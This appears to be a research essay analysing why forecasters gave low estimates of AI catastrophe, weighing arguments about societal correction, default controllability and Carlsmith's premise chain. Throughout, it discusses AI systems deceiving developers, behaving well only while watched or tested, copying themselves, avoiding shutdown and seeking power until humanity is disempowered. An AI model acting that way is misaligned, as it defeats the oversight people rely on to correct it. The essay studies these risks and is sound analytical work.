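| Hank | If AI does more and more harm or threatens human power, people will try to stop it | Societal correction | Asserted |
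| Kim | People will react to a growing threat | Societal correction | Asserted |
| Blake | Humanity's collective sense of self-preservation is stronger than worried people think | Societal correction | Supported |
| Gus | As papers show AI pursuing resources or self-protection, people will not trust it to act by itself | Societal correction | Supported |
| James | If evaluators find AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown, people will increase their work on alignment and guardrails | Both | Supported |
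| Ume (concerned) | Dangers will show before they become critical, and people can deal with them then | Both | Asserted |
| Teshi (concerned) | AI will become dangerous gradually enough for people to learn by trial and error | Default controllability | Supported |

Seven of the 11 skeptics appear in the table, so these views were not limited to one or two people. But only one passage includes a defense of its assumption, even though the participants were chosen for their reasoning and worked for a median of 80 hours.

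In a list of the skeptics' main arguments about timing, Rosenberg and colleagues quote Ume's sentence again, along with remarks by Quentin and Zoe. All three were in the concerned group, but a reader who doesn't know what the aliases mean could easily take them for skeptics. FRI had good reason to treat the resemblance between the two sides' accounts as a sign that they understood each other. The resemblance is weaker evidence of what the skeptics relied on, because a good opponent will often fill in a step missing from the other side's argument.

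### Two claims about how society would respond

Rosenberg and colleagues name four key drivers of the disagreement in their summary. The fourth is how adequately each group expected society to respond to dangers from advanced AI, but the evidence for this driver is thinner than its place in the summary suggests. The chapter on long-term expectations opens with only two of the four, the time until AI far exceeds humans and the chance of dangerous goals, and organizes its discussion of reasons around them. The forecasts the summary offers in support cover when AI will become powerful, when it will displace humans, and how likely bad outcomes are over a thousand years. None measures trust in governments or the public.

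A question from FRI's survey on long-term outcomes comes closer. Participants estimated the chance that someone develops powerful AI by 2100 but it is not widely deployed and does not cause extinction. The median skeptic gave 20.4% and the median concerned participant gave 4%. The reason for not deploying it widely could be coordinated human decisions, high costs or anything else, so only some of the skeptics' 20.4% represents deliberate restraint.

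The chance that powerful AI is built but not widely deployed would explain little of the skeptics' low forecasts. If powerful AI has a 90% chance of arriving and a 20.4% chance of arriving without wide deployment, it is not widely deployed in about 23% of the cases where it exists. Removing all the risk from those cases would reduce a forecast of 20% to about 15%. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but the skeptics must have expected powerful AI to be safe in most cases even after deployment. That could reflect laws and guardrails, or a belief that AI would have no reason to kill.

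The skeptics' forecasts suggest they thought correction might well fail to prevent AI from doing enormous damage. Another part of the survey covered extinction, a halving of the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale, each caused by AI. The median skeptic gave a 7.6% chance that at least one of these would happen before 2100, and 30% over the next thousand years. The concerned group's figures were 35% and 40%. The skeptics were much more confident that the damage would stop short of an existential catastrophe, at least this century.

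The second claim is that skeptics expected society to respond well if AI showed early signs of harming people. Its footnote quotes James on guardrails and Claire on the many steps between the present and extinction, but neither quote describes a response to early harm. James is talking about engineering or regulation before any harm occurs, and Claire is talking about probability.

A later footnote on the skeptics' general outlook gives better support. In it, Hank says that people would react if AI behaved in increasingly harmful ways, and Kim says something similar more briefly. So FRI's description of the skeptics was fair, even though the quotations beside it don't establish it. But Hank predicted only that people would "try and stop it". That doesn't show that society would respond *well*, because even a serious attempt can come too late, or work in one country and fail in another.

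Blake's answer in the closing survey gives a reason to expect the attempt. Blake named humanity's reaction to AI as the main disagreement between the groups, and thought people had a stronger collective sense of self-preservation than the concerned group believed. Nobody in the concerned group named policy as the main disagreement, perhaps because they did not doubt that people want to survive. They objected, as Zoe put it, that the more economic impact people expect from AGI, the harder it becomes to coordinate on safety, because access to the best models could become a strategic advantage. On this view, a demonstration of AI's dangerous power would frighten people but also show them what they could gain by developing it first.

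The skeptics knew this argument. When FRI asked them for the other side's best points, Ash mentioned incentives to abandon caution, and Kim wrote that people would not deploy AGI safely even if they could. The study's main text does not quote any skeptic answering the argument.

### A dispute about testing and guardrails

Dean gave the study's most careful defence of the view that AI is controllable by default. Dean argued that an AI short of superintelligence could not deceive humans well, so they would catch it. Dean also thought deception would use resources and make the system's behaviour more complex, so a deceptive system was unlikely to perform as well as an honest one. Dean compared this with programs that learn to play the video game Mario and end up standing still, because that is the easiest way to satisfy a badly designed training target. In Dean's view, what people call power-seeking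 tends to make systems worse at their tasks.

If Dean is right, developers can catch a system that lies, and they have a commercial reason to prefer honest ones. Together, these protections would answer the objection that an AI might behave well only while people are watching.

Stella, from the concerned group, described a fault that would get past both protections. A system trained on human data may copy human behaviour in familiar situations without sharing the thinking behind it, much as a person can predict what an animal will do without thinking like the animal. In a new situation, the system may behave in ways nobody intended. It behaves well in testing without deceiving anyone, so it doesn't have the added difficulty of lying, and testers have no lie to catch. The Mario example doesn't address this fault either, since anyone can see that a character is standing still.

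Dean could have replied with Teshi's argument from gradual progress, that developers would meet most new situations early, while their systems were still too weak to do much damage. The study's main text quotes no such reply, but it puts Dean's and Stella's remarks in separate lists, so Stella may have been answering someone else.

Stella's point most closely fits a claim that an unnamed skeptic had made. The skeptic agreed that a vastly superintelligent AI would take power, and would have been surprised if it did not. But they expected it to have human values anyway, because developers would train it on human data with human goals and restrictions, and it would descend from earlier AIs trained the same way. This claim is about the AI's motives, not about correcting it, but it depends on ordinary training doing what its designers hope.

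Stella also objected to guardrails more generally, arguing that sooner or later someone will give a highly intelligent system a goal with no natural limit, and that the system will be dangerous if they specify the goal badly. A safe system built earlier helps only if it can stop the dangerous one, and it probably can't if it is safe because its makers restricted what it can do. James's point that an imperfect guardrail can still be very good doesn't answer this objection, because even a perfect guardrail protects people only from the system it is attached to.

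If one careless actor is enough, as team 341 wrote in the tournament, then either every developer that could build a dangerous system has to build ones that are controllable by default, or law and coordination have to stop the exceptions. A forecaster who relies on engineers alone is assuming that even the least careful of them will build controllable systems.

The best answer to Stella's objection came from Stella, who gave it in the closing survey as one of the skeptics' strongest arguments. Stella reasoned that if AI progress is smooth, a dangerous system will not be much smarter than other AIs. Many nearly equal systems would have their own reasons to keep it out of military computers and to preserve the existing social and economic order, so humanity might avoid disaster by default. Kim similarly said that AGIs that want to survive will want to prevent deadly AGIs. The argument works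 only if the other systems can detect the threat and don't prefer to join it. Still, it is more specific about who would stop a dangerous AI than anything the study's main text quotes from a skeptic.

### Which outcome needs explaining

Teshi offered an explanation for why the two groups kept talking past each other. Teshi wrote that the skeptics take a default-success approach, multiplying the probabilities of the events needed for humans to go extinct, while the concerned take a default-failure approach, doing the same for the events needed for humans to survive.

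An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a skeptic lists four things that must go wrong and gives each a 30% chance. The chance of extinction is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%. Suppose a worried forecaster lists three things that must go right and gives each a 70% chance. The chance of survival is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, which leaves a 66% chance of disaster. Both used moderate numbers, and the worried forecaster is fairly optimistic about each step.

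The skeptic's calculation is wrong if the list leaves out other routes to extinction, and the worried forecaster's is wrong if there are other ways to survive. Both are also wrong if the steps are related. A company that skips safety work because it is in a race probably operates in a country that is also in a race, so an engineering failure makes a regulatory failure more likely, and the second 30% should be higher.

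Forecasters who treat success as the default can also assume, without arguing for it, that people will correct problems. If any event needed for extinction fails to happen, they count the outcome as safe and don't have to say who made it safe. Three skeptics named the long chain of necessary events as their main disagreement with the worried experts. They may have been right about the chain's length, but several of its links consist of people failing to notice or stop something, and giving those links a low probability assumes that people will probably correct the problem.

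Gus thought there was about a 15% chance that a sentient AI would aim at human extinction, and suspected that a few other skeptics would find that high. No skeptic ended the project above 2% for existential catastrophe, so other considerations must have reduced Gus's figure by a factor of at least seven. Gus mentioned several, including doubts that superintelligence would arrive by 2100 and the difficulty of killing everybody. Gus also expected people not to trust AI to act by itself, but didn't indicate how much this contributed to the reduction.

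Blake came closest to arguing the point about society with an opponent. In a call with Wesley, a concerned participant, Blake warned against looking only at technical advances, because humans would make the decisions through political structures and regulation. In reply to Blake's general case, Wesley is quoted as saying that there are loads of ways AI could go and very few of them leave humans alive. That is a plain statement of default-failure, but it doesn't address Blake's claim about politics. Blake did not explain which political decisions would be made well. Each started from assumptions that seemed to put the burden of proof on the other.

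Readers disagreed about this burden of proof too. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, one reader argued that history favored the skeptics, because neither AGI nor technology that could kill everyone had ever existed. The worried experts were predicting a break with the past, the reader said, so they had to explain why it would happen. Another reader agreed that this was why their arguments were long but didn't think it excused the length. This reader said that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade a group of people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument isn't good enough.

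The second reader's argument is a good reason to distrust a confident forecast of doom, but it gives much less support to the belief in correction. Nobody has yet had to control a superintelligence, so there is no record of success at it, and the two groups were arguing partly about whether people's success with earlier technologies carries over.

### Regulation in the high forecasts

The concerned group also made an assumption it did not argue for. Of the six members who lowered their forecasts, three gave policy responses as the reason. The study took place just after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, when regulators and the public were starting to pay attention to AI.

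One participant lowered their forecast from 60% to 30%, partly because a shift in public opinion and a statement by leading figures made a slowdown or halt in research seem more likely. A second went from 25% to 20% because the relevant people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. A third went from 21% to 18% after thinking more about regulation, and admitted "I did not really include this as part of my original model". They now thought it somewhat likely that at least the European Union and the United States would adopt rules that meaningfully reduced the risk.

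Leaving regulation out of a model has the same effect as assuming it will achieve nothing. If a skeptic deserves criticism for assuming that correction will happen, so does this participant for assuming that it won't, although the participant noticed the omission and said so. They also asserted their new belief without saying which rules they had in mind or how the rules would work. The participant who halved their forecast had at least pointed to something that had happened.

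The other three reductions had little to do with policy. One person had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no explanation.

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed an inconsistency in the concerned participants' forecasts. When FRI asked these participants how they would react if particular policies passed, they often expected to change their forecasts very little. Yet some changed their forecasts substantially when policy attention increased, before most of those policies existed. People may be poor at predicting what will reassure them. These participants may also have cared less about any single law than about whether those in power had begun to take the danger seriously.

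Several concerned participants also thought that warnings would prompt people to act. Some said they would be less worried if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Zoe thought this would show that testing was good enough to reveal such behaviour. Riley expected it to make an adequate policy response more likely but also to mean that dangerous AI was closer, and could not say which mattered more. James, a skeptic, had also predicted that such a finding would increase safety efforts. The two groups therefore partly agreed about how people would react, but disagreed about whether the reaction would be enough.

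The three who cited policy lowered their forecasts by between a seventh and a half because they had become more hopeful about a response. If everyone in the concerned group had halved their original forecast, the largest of these reductions, the group's median would have been 12.5%, still about 100 times the skeptics' final figure. For confidence in correction alone to explain the rest of the gap, the skeptics would have needed far more of it than any of these three had gained.

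## Superforecasters' estimates for each premise of a risk argument

Participants in the tournament and the 2023 debate could choose how much to write about correction, and most wrote little. In another project, which overlapped with both, superforecasters received an argument for AI catastrophe divided into six premises and gave a probability for each, so those who expected people to contain dangerous AI had to express that expectation as a number.

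In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) set out the argument and gave his own probabilities. The argument covers only one danger, that AI systems will seek power over people because something is wrong with their goals. It concerns systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware (APS). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what they would gain from power over humans.

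Each probability in the table supposes that the premises above it are true. The short names are for convenience.

| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
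| Large failures | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for routes to disaster that don't fit the premises. He doesn't claim much precision. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but the six numbers in the report are still from 2021.

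An existential catastrophe here means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. People could survive one, so the XPT teams' argument about remote survivors doesn't apply.

Hadshar compares the 14% for the first four premises with the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe. The two sides may be closer than this suggests, because the XPT question required a tenth of humanity to die, while the four premises require only a trillion dollars of damage. That is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and one estimate Carlsmith cites puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone at $16 trillion.

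### Where correction enters the chain

Alignment difficulty is mainly a question about engineering before a system is released. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. He was less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaved well in the circumstances it actually met, which is all the premise requires. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many of a system's faults before release, unless the system deceived its developers. He therefore gave considerable weight to controllability by default. He also counted regulation, liability and public backlash as reasons not to deploy a doubtful system, so his estimate for this premise already includes some societal correction.

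Correction matters most directly to the disempowerment premise. Carlsmith uses "correction" for cases in which people notice that a deployed system is seeking power and stop it. A laboratory might shut down an AI after seeing it try to open a Bitcoin wallet. A system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be much harder to remove. Correction includes both repairs by developers and action by governments, so a low estimate for disempowerment could reflect a belief that developers would fix the system or that governments would act.

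He had several reasons to think containment might work. A power-seeking system may need money, factories and computing power, and advanced chip plants cost billions of dollars. It would have to hack past the defences that existed by then, some of them run by other AI. It might also have to compete with other misaligned systems. Even so, he thought a world that had already suffered a trillion dollars of damage would be in a dire position, and he gave humanity a 60% chance of avoiding disempowerment.

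Correction also affects the number for large failures, because Carlsmith expected a good many warning shots before any failure on that scale. For the large failure to happen, people would have to respond to those warnings inadequately. He gave three reasons why they might:

- Developers may remove the symptom and leave the fault. Penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect.
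- More capable systems can better predict which behaviour people will catch. Visible misbehaviour may then become rarer even if the goals have not improved, and people may conclude that they have solved the problem.
- Some developers will continue anyway, because they think the risk is small or want the profit, and cautious competitors will feel pressure to follow.

His example for the last of these is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments were discussing it at the highest levels by the late 1960s, yet emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote. He admits the comparison is imperfect, partly because harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its source.

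### What the superforecasters answered

The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker, started the superforecasting project in 2022. Open Philanthropy took over the funding after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters, ten of whom it classed as AI experts, to review the report. The reviewers gave their first estimates alone in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform, where the reviewers could challenge one another and revise their estimates, and where other superforecasters added their own. A final round of updates followed in May 2023.

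The last column below shows what happens to Carlsmith's total of 5.1% when the superforecasters' final median replaces his number for that premise alone.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | New total for Carlsmith's chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | 6.3% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | 5.8% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% | 7.4% |
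| Large failures | 65% | 30% | 25% | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 2.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% | |

Disempowerment lowers the total most, by a factor of eight. With the medians from 2022, it would also lower the total most, but by a smaller margin, to 1.7% compared with 2.4% for large failures.

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, including alignment difficulty. If they had expected ordinary engineering to make AI safe before release, they should have been less pessimistic about these premises. Their medians for the first four premises multiply to about 10%, compared with his 14%, so they seem to have thought it nearly as likely as he did that power-seeking AI would cause a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. The gap is much wider for disempowerment, which comes to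 about 0.5% on their medians and 5.4% on his estimates.

Separate estimates for each premise show which steps keep the total low, which is hard to see in the free-form rationales. If large failures and disempowerment were both certain and the other four medians stayed the same, the superforecasters' total would rise from 0.2% to 17%, much like the invented Forecaster B's.

The 5% for disempowerment reflects more than trust in correction. A forecaster might think that AI systems capable of a trillion dollars of damage would still be too weak to take over, even if people responded badly. Someone who expects APS systems to arrive in 2065 could also give a low number because the 2070 deadline leaves only five years for people to lose control of the world. Asked separately, the superforecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%, assuming that AGI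 exists by 2070. The later date may account for much of the difference between that figure and their 1%, though the questions also define the technology differently. The superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance of existing by 2070 and AGI only 40%.

The 40% estimate for catastrophe is mostly a judgment about how bad a permanent loss of human power would be, rather than a forecast of what AI or people will do. Carlsmith regarded this premise as largely a question of ethics. A superforecaster who thought a world run by AI might still be good could give a low estimate without expecting anyone to correct the AI.

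Individual estimates also varied widely around the medians. In the first round, estimates for disempowerment ranged from zero to 70%, and five of the 21 superforecasters gave 30% or more. Those classed as AI experts had a median of 65% for alignment difficulty, compared with 40% for the others, but their median for large failures was lower, at 13.5% compared with 40%. With groups of ten and eleven, these differences may be due to chance, but the AI experts' higher estimate for alignment difficulty is the opposite of what one would expect if technical knowledge mainly made people confident in alignment.

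### The reasons behind low numbers

Seventeen of the 21 superforecasters let Good Judgment publish their reviews. Carlsmith wrote that their arguments had not moved him much. He took the group's low numbers as some evidence against his own view, but was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters on long-range questions without arguments he found persuasive. He also suggested that good forecasters' advantage may lie in how they weigh considerations, which is harder to put into words than the considerations themselves.

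The survey's format probably led the superforecasters to explain their estimates in less detail. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the survey for an earlier group of reviewers, allowed short answers and told reviewers they need not repeat points the report had already discussed. The superforecasters completed a very similar survey. Since the report discusses warning shots and containment at length, a reviewer who agreed with that discussion had little reason to write about either.

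Several of the twelve reviewers in the earlier group gave reasons for low estimates on the same premises. The table shows grades for their main claims, on the same scale used for the tournament rationales. These grades are based on summaries of a few lines each, so some points may be better argued in the full reviews.

| Reviewer | Premise and estimate | Claim | Belief | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
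| Garfinkel | Alignment difficulty, 15% | Selecting AI that doesn't seek power may prove easy in practice | Default controllability | Asserted |
| Wallace | Alignment difficulty, 30% | Knowing how to build APS systems at all is probably bound up with understanding their goals | Default controllability | Supported |
| First anonymous reviewer | Large failures, 10% | Warning shots and feedback will prevent them; climate change misleads as a comparison, because far more actors can emit than can build APS systems | Societal correction | Defended |
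| Aschenbrenner | Disempowerment, 20% | Correction is fairly easy with many competing powers, good cybersecurity, control of computing power and help from other AI | Both | Supported |
| Second anonymous reviewer | Disempowerment, far below 1% | People's misuse of AI may provide the warning shots and prompt correction | Societal correction | Supported |

These arguments are more specific than most from the XPT. The first anonymous reviewer gave a good but limited answer to Carlsmith's own example. If only a handful of organisations can build a dangerous system, governments have far fewer actors to control than with carbon emissions. The same reviewer gave disempowerment a 90% chance once large failures had happened, so nearly all of this reviewer's confidence in correction applied to the period before those failures. The superforecasters' medians imply that more of their confidence applied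 to the period afterwards.

Aschenbrenner thought correction would be relatively easy unless AI abilities grew explosively or many systems deceived people together over a long period. People who give high estimates worry most about these two cases, so his claim depends on how likely the cases are.

Two of the more worried reviewers doubted that useful warnings would come. Kokotajlo, who put the overall risk at 65%, thought suitable warning shots could fail to happen in many ways. Soares, who put it above 77%, argued that only a narrow range of ability would allow an AI to do great damage while people could still correct it, because a weaker system would cause little alarm and a stronger one would win. The superforecasters gave their 5% estimate on the assumption that an AI failure had already cost a trillion dollars, and they still expected humanity to keep its power almost every time. But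 if Soares is right, many failures of that size would come from systems too capable to stop.

### The objection to multiplying premises

Soares and Kokotajlo also objected to the method. Critics call the problem the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a person divides an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and gets a very small overall probability largely because there are so many steps.

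Carlsmith lists three ways this can happen. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat connected events as nearly independent. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the total. The conclusion may also be true even if a premise is false, because disaster can happen in another way.

Failing to imagine that the earlier premises are true matters most when estimating the chance of correction. A hypothetical forecaster might think the world is equally likely to turn out careful or careless with AI. In a careful world, large failures have a 10% chance of happening and, if they do, a 10% chance of growing into disempowerment. In a careless world, both chances are 80%. Averaged over the two worlds, the chance of large failures is 45%. But if one happens, the world is probably careless, so the chance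 of disempowerment rises to 72%. The correct chance of both events is 0.45 × 0.72, or about 32%. A forecaster who forgets to update uses the 45% average for both steps and gets 20%.

The superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment may reflect this mistake. By that point in the argument, aligned systems have proved much harder to build, and people have deployed dangerous ones that did a trillion dollars of damage. A forecaster should ask how well the people who let this happen would handle what came next. A disaster can also frighten people into acting, so 5% isn't necessarily too low, but a forecaster who gives that number should explain why people would respond so much better after the disaster than before it.

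In *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, Eli Lifland makes a related complaint that the report focuses on avoiding catastrophe when it should focus on how humanity reaches a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thinks this may bias readers towards low estimates. Teshi described the same difference in the 2023 study, in a remark about default success and default failure.

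Carlsmith accepts that the biases are possible but replies that some events do require many things to be true. Reducing an argument to one or two premises can hide those requirements, and a fault in one method doesn't show that another is better. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check is weak, as he partly concedes, because he was used to thinking in terms of six premises and tried to make his numbers agree.

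Good Judgment's survey asked the superforecasters whether the product of their six premise probabilities differed from the probability they would have given without the premises. In the first round, about a dozen of the 21 gave an overall estimate equal to that product, allowing for rounding. Two gave much higher overall estimates, one of 5% where the product was 0.007% and the other of 15% where it was 0.4%. Another gave a lower estimate, 12% where the product was 16%. So for most of the group, the overall estimate isn't an independent check on the multiplication, and where the two differed greatly, the overall estimate was higher.

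A reluctance to give high probabilities doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since the final median for incentives was 90% and several people had given individual premises 100%. But the group medians do show that people can be far less certain overall than their separate answers suggest. Between September 2022 and May 2023, the product of the medians for the premises fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, while the median overall estimate rose from 0.3% to 1%. Superforecasters who joined in between could account for part of this, and the product of medians from different people need not equal their median overall estimate. Still, the final overall estimate is five times the product, so at least one of the group's numbers was probably too low for what the group believed. If disempowerment alone made up the difference, its value would be about 24%.

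## Published arguments that dangers will be noticed and corrected

The superforecasters gave numerical estimates about correction but published few reasons for them. Others have argued at length that developers or institutions will deal with dangerous AI in time, and their arguments give some idea of how the forecasters could have defended their estimates.

Some of these advocates also gave estimates of the risk, which are higher than the superforecasters'. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at Berkeley, guessed that there was a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further effort from those worried about the long-term future. The remaining 10% is about 26 times the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38%, though Shah's guess was extremely rough and had no deadline.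 Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, described Shah's 90% as unusually large. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of extinction at 1% in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply from a more pessimistic writer. A forecaster who fully accepted either argument would need further reasons to go as low as 0.38%.

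### Weak systems fail first

Shah's main reason for optimism was that AI would improve gradually. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. AI abilities will grow gradually, so people will use many weaker systems before anyone builds one that could kill everybody.
2. A fault that would make a powerful system deadly will also make weaker systems fail, in ways that people survive.
3. People will understand what went wrong.
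4. Developers will remove the cause as well as the symptom.
5. The repair will still work in stronger systems.

Shah expected several people to object that researchers would only "hack around" a failure and release the system again. He was not sure why their intuitions differed from his.

Shah's evidence was the response to unfairness in AI. After someone noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair, researchers did a great deal of work on the problem. Companies kept the systems in use meanwhile, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. This is better evidence that people notice faults than that they fix them, since Shah did not claim that the researchers had removed the unfairness. Leaving a faulty system in use would also be much riskier if the fault could kill people.

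A repair can also hide a fault, which was Carlsmith's worry about penalising AI for lying. Developers can guard against this by testing the repaired system in situations they did not use for the repair, where a superficial fix should fail. But this safeguard doesn't work if the system can recognise tests.

Shah thought almost any route to extinction would involve deception, because people would switch off an AI that didn't plan around them. He would therefore be very surprised if nobody had seen AI deceive people in an earlier, less harmful case. When an interviewer asked whether people might fail to recognise what they were seeing, Shah replied that it would be strange if a system deliberately hid information and nobody investigated, but he admitted he had no particular argument that this couldn't happen.

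A weak system that has bad aims but behaves well is a more difficult case. If it can foresee that people would catch and retrain it, it has a reason to wait, and it looks safe to its developers. The best reply is that this foresight also develops gradually, so systems should go through a stage when they can attempt deception but are bad at predicting whether it will work. Since companies run the same system in millions of conversations, people should catch some of the attempts.

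### Progress has been faster than forecasters expected

The XPT is a limited check on how well forecasters judged the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both superforecasters and experts underestimated progress through mid-2025, although both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public across all the near-term questions. One of the superforecasters' misses was the 2.3% chance they gave AI of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

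These misses suggest that people may have less time between the first visible fault and the first system that could do irreversible harm. They don't refute the argument from gradual progress, because progress can be both gradual and fast.

Suppose a forecaster expects this period to last ten years and expects governments to take four years after the first alarm to pass and enforce a law. The law then takes effect with six years to spare. If AI improves twice as fast, the period lasts five years and the law takes effect with one year to spare. Faster progress may weaken default controllability less than societal correction, because engineers learn from each new system and there may be just as many systems in the shorter period.

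Another possibility is that AI reached these abilities early but will improve at the expected rate from now on. The period between warning and danger would then be as long as the forecaster thought, but it would start sooner, when governments had prepared less. The near-term questions don't settle which possibility is correct.

Both groups of forecasters also overestimated improvements in climate technology, expecting a remedy to arrive sooner than it did. The Hypermind forecasters whom an XPT team cited had made a similar mistake on the one benchmark related to AI safety. Two examples are too few to establish a general bias, but they count against team 339's claim that forecasters tend to underestimate defence.

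Even very slow change may not lead to correction. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes how many AI-related harms could gradually weaken economic and political structures until some event causes an irreversible collapse. Each harm might be small enough to tolerate, so people would have plenty of time to act but no obvious moment to do it. Shah himself mentioned a related possibility, that even if no AI system deceived them, people might hand over the economy piece by piece to systems that did the work better, until they had little say in it.

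Shah's 90% doesn't cover that case, because he considered only AI that works against people. Most outcomes of this kind would not count as extinction in the XPT either.

### Firms have a commercial reason to fix faults

Another argument relies on customers. It appears in Dean's claim that deceptive systems would perform worse than honest ones, and can be set out in four steps:

1. Customers won't pay for AI that does things they don't want.
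2. A firm that sells unreliable AI will therefore lose money unless it fixes the faults.
3. The faults that could kill people also make AI unreliable in ordinary use.
4. Firms will therefore fix the dangerous faults as part of their normal business.

The first two steps are fairly safe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Google took its Gemini image generator offline for more testing after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, which Google's chief executive called unacceptable. Google did this without an order from a regulator.

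The third step is much weaker. Customers can punish only the faults they see, and a system that behaves well until it has enough power to misbehave will satisfy them up to that point. Some faults may even attract customers. Many users will enjoy talking to a chatbot that flatters them, though its developers may not have intended it to have that aim.

Firms also have too little reason to prevent very large disasters, even when they know about the risk. Suppose a fault has one chance in 10,000 of causing $100 trillion of damage, and fixing it would cost $1 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the repair is worthwhile for the world as a whole. But a firm worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, which is less than the repair would cost it.

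Shah partly answered this problem by arguing that extinction would be as bad for the people running an AI company as for everyone else. This gives them a strong motive to avoid it if they believe their own system might kill them, but a weaker one if they think a rival will build the same system anyway. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) examines this kind of race as part of a wider study of how humanity might survive AI. Each competitor could gain a great deal by winning, while everyone shares the risk, and a firm that stops can't make its rivals stop.

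A company or army in a race may accept a little less control over its AI in return for much more power, even though it has reason to want control, since a weapon that ignores its owner is useless. Cappelen and colleagues suspect that this trade will often be tempting, and note that developers have not stopped at systems with almost no chance of doing serious harm. A firm may fix every known fault in its current product and, encouraged by that success, build a stronger one whose faults it doesn't yet know.

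Governments can improve firms' incentives by making them pay for the damage they cause or carry insurance. But if the commercial argument depends on such laws, it relies on societal correction and isn't a separate reason for confidence.

### Developers can look inside AI and retrain it

Pope and Belrose's case begins with the tools available to developers. Current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Their developers can read and change every weight, and can run the same system again and again in slightly different situations. Nobody can do this with a dog or a child. The argument goes roughly as follows:

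1. Developers can inspect AI systems, experiment on them and adjust them directly.
2. People have much weaker tools for influencing animals and one another.
3. Those weaker tools are usually good enough to produce acceptable behaviour.
4. Developers should therefore be able to give AI acceptable aims, and correct the aims if they are wrong.

*Quick takes on AI is easy to control* accepts that access to a system's weights is a reason for hope, but argues that having the weights is far from understanding what happens inside the system. Its author expects people to understand AI eventually, but worries that someone might build a dangerous system before researchers know enough to make it safe.

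A defender can reply that retraining doesn't require understanding. Training automatically adjusts the weights in whatever direction improves the system's results, whether or not anyone knows what each weight does. Parents have no comparable way to change a child's secret wishes. But training responds to the results it measures, so there may be little pressure to remove a bad aim that doesn't change the system's behaviour during training. Shah, despite his optimism, continued to disagree with most machine-learning researchers about whether training a model on a sensible measure of success is enough for a good outcome. *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, a later interview with 80,000 Hours, covers why he doubts that it is.

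In 2019 Shah had hoped that inspection would get easier as AI improved. A system that performs a narrow task can rely on odd patterns that people never use. His example was an image classifier that seemed to have a detector for "lemon tennis balls". A more general system would need broadly useful concepts, such as objects, causes, wants and deception. Researchers might then find a part of the network that detects when one person is deceiving another.

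When an interviewer asked why AI would not move beyond human concepts to better ones, Shah agreed that it eventually would. He expected it to pass through something like human concepts first, but called this expectation raw intuition. Swoboda and colleagues add that researchers can find explanations of an AI system that are plausible but misleading.

The comparison with people is also weak because parents and schools don't need to succeed every time. One badly brought-up person rarely has the power to hurt millions, and others can usually restrain them. If a company runs thousands of copies of a faulty AI system, they may all fail in the same way. A level of reliability that is good enough for humans could be far too low for a system that can outthink people.

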